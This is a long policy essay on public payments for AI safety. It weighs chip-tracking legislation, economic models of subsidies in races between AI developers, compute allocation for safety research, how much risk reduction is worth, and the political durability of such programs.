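Supporters have tried to attach the act to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report that Senator Jim Banks's office reposted, said a package of changes to the Senate's defense bill would include the act and two other bills on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The House passed its own defense bill that month, 216 to 212, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. In mid-November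 Congress was still negotiating, with a final text expected in December, so the Chip Security Act had not become law when December began.

### The case for the act and the industry's objections

Supporters mainly want to keep advanced chips out of China. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) cites a Reuters report that China's DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which American companies may not sell to China. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research center, also describes the smuggling as large-scale. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, John Moolenaar, an original sponsor of the act, urged Congress to put export-control legislation in the defense bill, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA* (2026).

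The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposes the act. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." It also argues that costly and unproven security features could make foreign customers trust American chips less.

Nvidia had made a related argument in August 2025, when its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that building backdoors and "kill switches" into chips would be a gift to hackers. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over concerns that its H20 chip could be tracked or shut down remotely.

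Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor and former physicist, disputes the claim that tracking is infeasible. He said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an *MIT Technology Review* interview. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

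The sponsors of the 2025 bill also see an advantage for chipmakers. They argue that if officials can detect smuggling more easily, those officials can loosen export controls and allow larger shipments to friendly countries.

The kill-switch objection doesn't apply to the act's basic requirement, which is meant to locate diverted chips rather than disable them. But Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, and the system would verify that license before the chip could connect. An outsider who could withhold or revoke the license would have much of the power Nvidia warned about, and a hacker who broke into the licensing system might too.

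Nvidia has since moved closer to the sponsors' position. In May 2025, Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On November 30, 2026, days after the board reinstated him, Nvidia said it would require non-American "neoclouds," the newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It also said it would support efforts in Congress to limit chip transfers, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026).

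Three days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "no company alone can stop smuggling." His prepared text, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), called for government and industry to work together but didn't mention the Chip Security Act. Some of this change probably reflects the company's political trouble that month, so it may not last.

### The companies that would sell the checks

In June 2026, a group of companies that sell tracking technology signed a letter supporting the act. One of them, GeoComply, checks customers' locations for Amazon Prime Video, the BBC and the betting company FanDuel. It called better location checks a straightforward win for American security and industry, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

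Like clean-energy companies, these firms would make money from the policy they support. They also have useful expertise. GeoComply's business depends on catching people who lie about their location, so it can challenge the claim that nobody knows how to do this.

But in the "green vortex," subsidies build an industry before it lobbies for restrictions, whereas the tracking firms grew by serving other industries and now want a restriction that would create new customers. The American chemical companies that came to support limits on ozone-destroying substances are a closer match, since they expected to sell the replacements. However, those companies were also the leading producers of the restricted chemicals. The tracking firms don't make AI chips, so their support doesn't reduce the opposition of the companies that do.

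Tracking firms may also gain less than they expect. If the law covered 2 million exported chips and a firm could charge $10 a year for each (both figures are invented), the whole market would be worth $20 million a year, too little to support many factories or jobs. Nvidia gives away Fleet Intelligence, and if Commerce accepted it as a security mechanism, Nvidia's customers would have little reason to pay anyone else. Nvidia might then become a more valuable supporter than all the tracking firms together, especially if its competitors had to spend money building their own tools.

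### A way to enforce limits

A secure chip is like an emissions monitor on a power plant's chimney, which helps only if someone enforces a limit on emissions. It can train the same models as an ordinary chip, so it doesn't replace a risky product the way solar power replaces coal. Location checks would support existing export controls. FlexHEG could support limits on training that governments haven't yet agreed to. Having the technology ready might make such an agreement easier, because each side could check the other's compliance without seeing its secrets.

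But both the research proposal and the 2025 bill raise the possibility of selling more chips abroad. If officials relaxed export controls because they could track the chips, other countries would have more computing power for training AI. Without limits on its use, the main result could be a larger number of powerful models, all trained on chips in approved locations.

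## Whether paying for safety lowers risk when developers compete

In the earlier coal and solar example, the utility needed a fixed amount of power, so each subsidized megawatt-hour of solar replaced one of coal. Across a whole economy, though, solar and coal can both stay in use. AI developers also react to one another, so a payment that makes one company more careful may lead its rivals to take more risks.

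### Subsidies without penalties

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, simulated the American energy system to 2050 under subsidies alone, a carbon price alone, or one followed by the other. With only subsidies, emissions fell quickly at first, but the decline stalled well short of deep cuts.

Suppose a region gets all 100 units of its electricity from coal, and subsidies add 60 units of solar. If people still use 100 units, coal falls to 40. If cheaper power leads them to use 120, coal falls only to 60. A carbon price would discourage both coal and the extra electricity use. ScienceBlog's *The Climate Policy Trap* reports that in some simulations, coal use stayed higher under subsidies than under a carbon price. Subsidies also become less effective over time, because the first dollars close the cost gap and later ones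 change fewer decisions.

The table compares paths that reach the same total emissions as a carbon price alone. The figures come from an essay by one of the researchers, Peng, in *What About Emissions?*

| Policy | Cut in emissions by 2030, compared with 2015 | Carbon price needed in 2050, compared with a carbon price alone |
|---|---|---|
| Steady subsidies, then a carbon price within 10 years | 32% | 11% higher |
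| Steady subsidies, then a carbon price after 20 years | 32% | Up to 40% higher |
| Subsidies that stop and start, then a late carbon price | 24% | 67% higher |

The higher prices follow partly from how the researchers set up the comparison, because a path that cuts emissions less early on has to cut them more later to reach the same total. The model also can't show whether subsidies make voters more willing to accept a carbon price, which was the main political argument for subsidies. Peng thinks the IRA was the first stage of a sequence that the United States never finished.

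Most of the AI payments considered so far are also subsidies without penalties, so they don't require any developer to stop training a risky model.

### A race between AI developers

McKay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager built a model of what subsidies do in a race, in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Two production functions describe what it gets:

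p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

- p is the performance of the developer's AI, and X_p is the computing it spends on performance.
- s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, and X_s is the computing it spends on safety. Odds of 9 mean nine chances in ten.
- β and α set how fast performance and safety grow with computing. At 0.5, a developer needs four times the computing to double the result.
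- θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. It represents the safety cost.
- B and A set how productive the developer is at each kind of work.

(The α here is different from the one in Canale's formula.) A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of the developers' total performance. The winner collects a prize unless someone causes a disaster, in which case every developer suffers a loss.

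Now suppose a subsidy lets a developer multiply both kinds of computing by c. Its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and computing doubles, the result depends on θ:

θ = 1.5: 2^(0.5 − 0.75) ≈ 0.84

θ = 0.5: 2^(0.5 − 0.25) ≈ 1.19

The same subsidy lowers a developer's chance of avoiding disaster from 90% (odds of 9) to about 88% in the first case and raises it to about 91% in the second.

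Developers in the full model choose their own split between safety and performance, but the threshold is the same. Cheaper computing makes identical developers safer if θ is below α/β and less safe if θ is above it. Above that threshold, safety computing has to grow faster than performance computing to keep the odds steady. A developer that doubles its performance computing needs 2.8 times as much safety computing if θ is 1.5, and 1.4 times as much if θ is 0.5.

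Nobody has measured θ for catastrophic risks. The nearest evidence is Canale's estimates, described earlier, which suggest a low θ for several everyday risks. But Canale measured effort against model size rather than the amount of computing.

### Why helping the more careful developer can backfire

A government might avoid this problem by subsidizing only the developer that takes safety most seriously, but Jensen and colleagues found that such a subsidy often lowers safety when that developer is only somewhat more careful than its rival.

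Suppose the careful developer has a 95% chance of avoiding disaster and its rival has a 90% chance. (These figures are invented.) If the two risks are independent, the chance that neither causes a disaster is

0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 86%

A modest subsidy raises the careful developer to 97%. The rival is now further behind, so it moves computing from safety to performance and falls to 85%:

0.97 × 0.85 ≈ 82%

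The careful developer can't make up for this, because even if it became perfectly safe, the total would be only 85%. Subsidizing the rival instead could work better, because a rival under less pressure gives up less safety, and the careful developer then won't give up as much to keep pace.

The result depends on what "careful" means. In this version, the careful developer believes it would lose more in a disaster. In another version, it believes safety is harder to achieve and so spends more on it. There, helping the careful developer is the better choice if the rival thinks safety takes almost no effort and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

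A very large subsidy also lowers risk in the model. If one developer gets computing so cheaply that nobody can compete with it, it no longer needs to race and can spend freely on safety. This assumes that developers care only about beating one another to a fixed prize. A company that wanted more powerful AI for its own sake would keep trying to improve performance. The policy would also leave a single company in control of the most advanced AI, a danger the model doesn't include.

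The researchers couldn't solve the equations exactly. They used a computer to find the outcome for many combinations of values and kept the patterns that held in all of them, so an untested combination could still be an exception.

### One unsafe developer may be enough

A ton of carbon dioxide does about the same harm whichever power plant emits it. If ten plants emit 10 tons each, cleaning up nine of them removes 90 of the 100 tons, whatever the tenth does.

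Suppose instead that nine AI developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a tenth has a 50% chance. (These numbers are invented too.) The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

1 − 0.99⁹ × 0.5 ≈ 54%

Making the first nine developers perfectly safe lowers the overall risk only to 50%, while bringing the tenth developer's risk down to 1% lowers it to about 10%. A subsidy that most of the industry accepts could therefore achieve very little if the most reckless developer turns it down. This is a realistic worry because voluntary payments for safety research appeal most to companies that already want to do some.

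Subsidies lower the total risk more when the developers are equally risky. If each of the ten posed a 5% risk, the total would be about 40%, and making nine of them safe would cut it to 5%. The case against subsidies is therefore strongest when one developer accounts for most of the risk.

Many everyday harms from AI do add up across companies, like carbon emissions. If one company's chatbot gives less bad medical advice, fewer people get hurt, even if other chatbots don't improve. Some payments also help no matter which developer fails. For example, the verified software that ARIA is funding would resist an attack by anyone's model. Even a careless company might adopt a cheap safety technique that everyone can use, provided it barely reduces performance.

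### Attaching conditions to the money

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager later compared three more targeted policies. A summary of that work, *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, reports that all three improve safety more than a computing subsidy that developers can use as they like:

- A subsidy only for safety research is the weakest of the three.
- A subsidy for developers that an auditor certifies will meet a safety threshold can be much more effective, both in cost and in the safety it produces.
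- A penalty for developers that miss the threshold can also be much more effective. The summary doesn't rank it against the certified subsidy.

One likely reason for the first result is that developers can shift their own money from safety to performance. If a company planned to spend $100 million on safety and the government pays $40 million of that, the company can spend $40 million more on performance and still do all the safety work it had planned. The tax credits discussed earlier have this weakness.

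The certified subsidy covers spending on both performance and safety, but only developers that will meet the threshold after receiving the money can get it. This guards against paying a company that is careful today but becomes less careful once it has more computing power. A rival that would otherwise react by cutting corners on safety can also qualify by meeting the threshold.

Developers might welcome a penalty for cutting corners, because it can leave them all better off. Suppose two developers each earn 3 if both are careful and 1 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. Each does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. A penalty of 2 for cutting corners would reduce a developer's earnings to 2 if it alone cuts corners and to −1 if both do. Both then choose to be careful and earn 3.

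Both of the stronger policies need an auditor who can tell whether a developer will meet the threshold, which is hard to judge for frontier models. If auditors can't judge this reliably, a subsidy for safety research may be the best policy available, even though it is the weakest in theory.

### When rewards work better than punishments

Rewards play a larger role in a different race model, from *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020). In each round, developers choose whether to follow safety precautions. Skipping them is free and makes a developer faster, but it may lead to a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

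If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the model has three ranges of risk:

| Chance of disaster without precautions | What is best for the group | What developers choose |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Speed | Speed |
| 33% to 78% | Precautions | Speed |
| Above 78% | Precautions | Precautions |

At the first boundary, the gain in speed exactly offsets the risk, since 1.5 × (1 − 0.33) ≈ 1. A policy is needed only in the middle range.

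The incentives in this model come from other developers. A careful developer can slow down a reckless one, for instance by reporting it to the authorities, or speed up another careful one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either choice also slows the developer that makes it. In the middle range, punishment generally reduced unsafe behavior at least as well as rewards did. Rewards did better when they slowed the giver a lot but sped up the recipient much more. In the low-risk range, strong punishment could stop fast development that was worth the risk, while rewards did not. Han and colleagues therefore favor rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment once the danger is clearly high.

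That advice depends on the assumption that a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it. If a disaster could kill people everywhere, few would accept a 30% chance of one in exchange for faster progress, and the argument for holding back on penalties would be much weaker. The model also involves favors and sanctions between companies, so it gives only indirect evidence about government payments.

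In Tsoy's market model, described earlier, competition has a more reassuring effect because companies lose money when their chatbots make mistakes, so safety helps them compete. In the race models, safety slows a developer down or takes computing away from performance. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes a chatbot less useful.

In Tsoy's economic model, minimum safety standards raise investment, whether they apply to the AI provider or to the companies using its AI. Strict standards cut profits, which could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so the results support standards for everyday errors but don't show what would happen in a race toward much more powerful AI.

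### Where the computing would come from

A developer that does more safety research has to take computing power from other uses, at least until it can buy more. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether that computing power should come from serving customers or from capability research.

The model covers 18 months, from the point when AI can automate coding to the point when it outperforms top human experts. One developer starts by using 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Without any change, the chance of a catastrophe is 75%, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A regulator then allows customers to lose 11.5% of the service they would have received over the period, or about two months' worth.

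If the computing comes only from customers, that allowance can raise safety research's share to about 15% throughout, which cuts the risk from 75% to 58%. Spending more of the allowance early works better, because early knowledge protects against all the later dangers. The best such plan starts with more than a third of all computing in safety research, returns to 5% by the midpoint of AI's progress, and cuts the risk to 51%. If the risk starts at 25% instead, this plan cuts it to 14%.

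Taking computing from capability research slows AI progress. This gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but the world also spends longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for better AI. At the baseline settings, moving a unit of computing to safety reduces danger 25% more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers.

Whether the extra benefit justifies the wait depends on how much computing customers could use after the 18 months, when the developer no longer needs any for capability research. If they could use more than 63.5% of all the developer's computing, they would lose a lot from a delay, and it is better to take the computing from customers now. If they could use less than that, capability research should give up some computing as well.

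Realistic inputs can change the answer. Once capability research uses more than 64% of a developer's computing, it becomes the cheaper source of computing for safety, no matter how much customers could use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's financial filing that at least 73% of the company's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and therefore concludes that safety computing should come from slowing capability work. But the 73% also includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

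The risk estimates depend heavily on two assumptions. Gan assumes safety research is so productive that a one-year pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The model also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. In one test where the danger continued, a plan with fixed shares left a 99% chance of catastrophe.

Gan's model includes only one developer and represents competition only through a rule that no advance may come more than 12 months late. If slowing down led a rival to cut corners, as in the race model, the benefits would be smaller. Gan also measures customers' losses in terms of service rather than dollars, so the results don't show how large a subsidy a developer would need to make the change.

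### How much would be worth spending?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that American policymakers place on preventing a death, about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 per person

Spread over 20 years, this is $5,000 a year. Jones concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Most versions of his more detailed model justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even with no weight given to future generations. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year, thousands of times the £27 million that the UK's Alignment Project awarded.

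The best amount to spend depends heavily on how well the spending reduces risk. An investment newsletter, *preventing the terminator scenario*, reports that the best amount in Jones's model is 5.9% of GDP if the money can reduce the risk by only 20% instead of half. It is 29.5% once the calculation includes future generations. If a subsidy had no effect on risk, the right amount would be zero, and in the race model some subsidies could make things worse. Jones's figures therefore measure how much a successful policy would be worth, but they don't show that paying developers would succeed.

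In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask the related question of how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. The answer depends mostly on risk aversion, which in these models measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling, so even enormous wealth can't make up for a small chance of losing everything. The table compares their results with those on slides by Jones.

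| Risk aversion | Largest risk worth taking: Jones | Largest risk worth taking: Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Not given | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 33% | 45% |
| 1.5 | Not given | 0.28% |
| 2 | 2% or less | About 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner calculate their figures by assuming that AI raises annual growth from 1.75% to 30% and that people discount future well-being by 3% a year. (Their text gives the third figure as 0.0028%, but their table lists a probability of 0.0028, or 0.28%.) They prefer values above 1, which fit most studies of how people behave, and conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety.

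Their very low estimates of tolerable risk also depend on how far consumption today exceeds the level at which life is only just worth living. The results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that level. If the multiple were 50, the same formula with a risk aversion of 1.5 would give a tolerable risk of about 9% instead of 0.28%.

The risk people would accept also depends on the type of benefit. Jones finds that if AI also cut death rates in half, even people with a risk aversion of 3 would accept a 25% risk, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. Growiec and Prettner count only gains in consumption.

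According to Gan, Jones ends his paper by asking whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. This would combine a penalty with a subsidy, as the climate researchers recommend, and the tax would affect reckless developers that would never apply for a grant. But in the race model, more expensive computing makes developers safer only when θ is above α/β. Below that threshold, the tax would make them less safe, and the research it funded would have to offset the added risk before it could lower risk overall.

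## Whether payments for safety could win lasting political support

Even if payments for AI safety lower risk, one Congress has to pass them and later ones have to keep them. The IRA passed with no votes to spare, and Republicans cut much of it within three years, although it had brought factories to many of their districts. Supporters of paying for AI safety think their policy has an easier path than the IRA did. Its opponents include both people who want less government and people who want much stricter rules.

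### Arbel's case for rewards

Arbel argues that tax credits for safety are easier to get through Congress than mandates. American officials increasingly see AI as a contest with China, and technology companies have persuaded many of them that even mild rules are European-style burdens. A senator who proposes a mandate has to defend restricting American companies, while one who proposes a tax credit can say that the country is investing in its lead in safe AI. Because the credit is optional, it imposes no compliance costs on companies that don't want it and doesn't slow anyone down. Arbel thinks this advantage grows as the race with China intensifies, because mandates become harder to pass.

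He also argues that rewards would prepare the way for rules. Beyond a few sensible steps, such as red teaming, nobody yet knows what a good AI safety law should require. Research funded by a credit could produce better tests and techniques. Once leading developers use a technique, courts can treat it as part of "reasonable care," the standard in negligence law, and hold other developers liable for skipping it, including those that never took the money.

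Arbel's main example is Volvo, which made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959 and let competitors copy it, nine years before federal law required seat belts in new cars. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators created their own safety institute before regulators adopted similar norms. Arbel wants AI companies to develop the same kind of culture, because their employees know about dangers that no inspector would find. In addition to payments, he proposes honors, including a presidential medal for perhaps three organizations a year. He concludes that rewards are worth having even if they solve only part of the problem, because they are cheap and don't rule out other policies.

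The examples are weaker than the argument. They show that voluntary safety practices can come before rules, but neither is evidence that subsidies produce them. The government didn't pay Volvo to develop the seat belt, and the nuclear operators acted after a frightening accident, in an industry that already needed federal licenses.

Lawmakers who oppose regulation don't necessarily support subsidies, either. A deregulatory Congress cut about $500 billion from the IRA's credits, and its bill left out the safety credit that Americans for Responsible Innovation had hoped to add.

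### Paying for a better-prepared government

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would put much of the money into government itself. They think AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years, but that nobody can predict what it will be able to do. A technology with major military uses will need some oversight, and a competent agency takes years to build. They want governments to avoid detailed rules for now and pay for the staff, testing and secure information channels that good rules would require.

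Rules can go out of date quickly. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind one of the world's leading systems.

Winter and Bullock would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, a permanent legal basis and more money. They would also raise pay for government experts and subsidize independent evaluators such as METR. They support a few light requirements too. The Biden administration proposed one such rule, which would have required about five companies to email the government every few months about their most advanced models.

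They say governments should be willing to spend almost without limit on such preparation. Suppose a program costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of preventing $100 billion in damage. (These figures are invented.) Its expected benefit is

0.05 × $100 billion = $5 billion

so it is worth funding even though the money will probably be wasted. This reasoning holds only if the spending can't do harm. Money for developers may fail that condition, since in the race model some subsidies increased risk. A testing agency is a safer bet because it doesn't give any developer more computing power.

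### The free-market objection

*Welcome to the Machine* (Crews 2026), written for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues that the most immediate danger in AI policy is the entanglement of government and industry. In Crews's view, subsidies, partnerships and standards boards favor a handful of dominant companies, and temporary programs rarely end. A future administration could use the same funding channels to push its political views into AI. Crews would bar the federal government from subsidizing preferred technologies and rely on competition, contracts and private insurance to contain the risks.

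The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic lends some support to his worry about political pressure. Winter and Bullock partly share that worry, so they leave broader emergency powers out of their plan. But they reply that if a model turned out to have great military value, even a government without expertise would step in, probably more harshly because it understood less. This is a good argument for a testing agency but a weaker one for a tax credit, which would teach the government little about AI.

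A related free-market criticism, made in Mises Wire, is that AI companies first wanted regulation to protect them from competitors and then wanted public money to finance their growth. Economists call alliances between sincere campaigners and businesses that profit from the same policy "Baptists and bootleggers," because Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales and bootleggers profited from them. A safety credit could create a similar alliance between researchers who want safer AI and companies that want lower taxes.

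### Public money for rich companies

On the left, Glickman, Kak and Myers West (2026), in *The Great AI Grift*, object to government support given without requiring anything in return. Kak and Myers West run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. The three point out that AI companies already benefit from state tax breaks for data centers and a $1 billion federal loan to reopen a nuclear plant that will supply Microsoft.

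Glickman and her co-authors draw a warning from the semiconductor industry. From the 1980s, administrations of both parties gave American chipmakers subsidies, antitrust exemptions and favorable trade deals. In 1986 the Reagan administration used the threat of sanctions to secure them 20% of the Japanese market. They argue that, with little oversight, Intel came to dominate the field and then stagnated. In 2025 the government took a 10% stake in Intel to shore up its finances.

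They are criticizing support for building AI, not for making it safer, but taxpayers could also ask why a safety credit should pay companies this rich. Arbel answers, as with orphan drugs, that a credit changes how a company divides its money. That is reasonable if the credit is large enough to change the decision.

Attaching conditions to the payments would answer the critics more directly. Winter and Bullock suggest that companies should have to meet federal security standards to receive grants and contracts, as many defense contractors already do. But a company can turn down a payment if meeting the conditions would cost more than the payment is worth, so fewer reckless developers will take part as the government asks for more in return.

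### Would payments replace binding rules?

Companies might also take the money and then argue that rules are unnecessary. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an early supporter of a safety credit, now puts binding rules first. In September 2026, 18 months after proposing the credit, it joined other groups in a letter to Senate leaders (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The groups wrote that the companies' voluntary transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They asked for government-set standards and mandatory independent audits.

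In *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, Nemitz (2026), a former European Commission official, distrusts OpenAI because of its record. The company now says it favors audits and incident reporting, but in 2024 it opposed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required safety plans and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Nemitz adds that the New Deal's labor and business reforms came from political pressure on companies and imposed legal duties on them.

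Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have already drafted a framework that would write CAISI and NAIRR, the public computing program, into law while overriding many state AI laws. It also includes some safety provisions for frontier models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Winter and Bullock would let Congress override state laws on a subject only after deciding how to handle that subject nationally.

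Arbel sees rewards as a complement to rules. Winter and Bullock tell people who want stricter limits to back their plan in the meantime, because a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance of passing soon. Neither argument guarantees that limits will follow the payments, and limits did not follow the IRA.

One of Winter and Bullock's suggestions, an "if-then" rule, could help if Congress passed it along with the money. For example, a license requirement could take effect automatically if government testers found that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Companies might accept a limit that would bind them only if the danger became real. A later Congress could still repeal the rule, but opponents would have to win a vote to do that, whereas today they only have to block one.

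### What OpenAI wants the government to fund

OpenAI has its own plan, a 13-page paper from April 2026 called *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The company's summary, OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, lists 11 ideas about the economy and nine about safety and accountability. Most of the expensive ones are in the economic group. They include:

- faster expansion of the electric grid, with help from investment credits and subsidies
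- affordable AI for everyone, on the model of electricity and internet access
- laboratories that use AI for scientific research
- a stronger safety net, with extra help when AI disrupts jobs
- rewards for employers that keep and retrain workers, similar to research tax credits

On safety, OpenAI wants research into tools that protect models and prevent misuse, a larger role for CAISI, a network of auditors and an international group of AI institutes.

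The economic proposals could do a lot of good, but several would also increase demand for OpenAI's products or lower its costs. In the coal and solar example, this would be like subsidizing all electricity, which doesn't favor the cleaner source.

Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, finds the safety proposals just as self-serving and argues that the company wants the public to pay for work it used to do itself. OpenAI dissolved the safety team it had promised 20% of its computing power, and the successor team lasted 16 months. His criticism is fair for research on OpenAI's own models but less so for auditing, because a company shouldn't control audits of its own products.

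OpenAI is less specific about who should pay. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases policy document focused on financial impacts and risks of AI* (2026), OpenAI suggests higher taxes on capital gains "at the top," on corporate income or on "sustained AI-driven returns," and raises the idea of a tax linked to automation. It also proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share of AI's profits, but would leave governments and AI companies to work out together how to finance it.

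OpenAI has since funded work on the questions it raised. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced $1 million in grants for 14 projects, an average of about $71,000 each, plus credits for using its models. One grant went to the Tax Foundation, a think tank, to study how to tax an economy that relies more on AI. The results are due in 2027.

### Who would defend the payments?

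The IRA spread its money widely, but that wasn't enough to protect it. The table compares the people the law paid with the likely recipients of safety payments. The clean-energy job count comes from the Energy Department and includes many jobs that existed before the law.

| | Clean energy under the IRA | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 487,990 people claimed the credit for new electric cars in 2023 alone | A few frontier developers, some hundreds of research teams and, in the UK, 84 specialist assurance firms |
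| Location | 78% of announced investment was in Republican districts | Developers mostly around San Francisco Bay, researchers mostly at universities |
| Jobs | About 3.5 million in 2023 | About 12,600 in UK assurance, many of them at AI developers; two to four people on a typical ARIA cybersecurity team |
| Need for the money | One Texas solar farm expected about $300 million in credits over ten years | High for researchers and small firms, low for the largest developers |

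The energy industry's experience suggests that political support depends heavily on where the benefits go. Resources explains that towns often support coal, oil and gas production despite the pollution because it brings well-paid jobs, royalties for landowners and tax revenue for schools. A safety team in San Francisco offers no similar benefits to a town in Ohio. AI's most visible local presence is the data center, and by one count local opposition has blocked or delayed about $156 billion worth of these projects.

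*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, points out that climate change has billions of emitters while AI has only a handful of frontier developers. Having so few developers helps regulators, but a policy that depends on its recipients' political support is better off with many recipients.

Frontier developers and their investors have political power. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favor light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. One of that group's leaders, former congressman Brad Carson, also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation. These figures predate most of the 2026 campaign, so they understate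 the final totals. Both groups exist mainly to influence regulation rather than to win subsidies for safety.

Developers would have little reason to lobby hard for a safety credit. Meta plans up to $145 billion in capital spending this year, and the $65 million credit in the earlier example would be less than 0.05% of that. If Congress threatened both the credit and the deduction for all research, a developer would probably fight for the deduction, much as carmakers seem to have prioritized the manufacturing credit in 2025.

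Academics, small assurance firms and teams like those that ARIA funds would lose most if the money stopped. They need the money and understand the work, but they have few votes and little to spend on lobbying. A program that hasn't yet paid anyone is politically weaker still. California, for example, passed a law in 2025 calling for CalCompute, then left it out of the next year's budget.

However, a small program may not need many defenders. Congress spared the IRA's support for advanced nuclear and geothermal power, which cost little and appealed to both parties. Similarly, the Trump administration kept CAISI, which began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, but replaced "Safety" in its name with "Standards and Innovation." The name change was one of the concessions needed for it to survive. Public compute also has a modest political advantage because universities in many states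 can use it.

### Who would pay?

Congress could pay for a small program without raising taxes. A testing agency with a budget of $100 million a year would cost about 30 cents per American, and few people would notice its effect on the deficit. A program of 1% of GDP a year, which most versions of Jones's model justify, would cost nearly $900 per American. If Congress added that much to the deficit every year, people would almost certainly ask who should pay for it.

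Taxing AI companies is an obvious way to fund the payments. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes a tax on tokens, which would fall on AI companies and their business customers. It also includes several taxes on computing equipment and chips, which would fall on data-center operators and on companies that import or export chips.

Even a low rate could raise far more than current safety programs cost. Suppose buyers purchase 5 million AI chips a year at $30,000 each and pay a 1% tax. (The number of chips and the rate are invented.) The tax would raise

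5,000,000 × $30,000 × 0.01 = $1.5 billion

or enough to run 15 agencies with $100 million each. A token tax would be harder to apply evenly, because a company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't buy tokens from anyone. A chip tax would reach that company when it bought the hardware, but it would also reach a laboratory that uses the same chips to forecast the weather.

Either tax would create losers, which subsidies were meant to avoid. The IRA's credits lowered what a utility paid for solar power without charging the owners of coal plants for it. Congress raised money through other parts of the law, including a minimum tax on large corporations and savings on Medicare drugs. A chip tax would fall on the companies building data centers, which have the money and the lobbyists to fight it. They could also warn that the tax would help China, the same argument that led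 Arbel to prefer rewards to mandates. Customers would share the cost if developers raised their prices.

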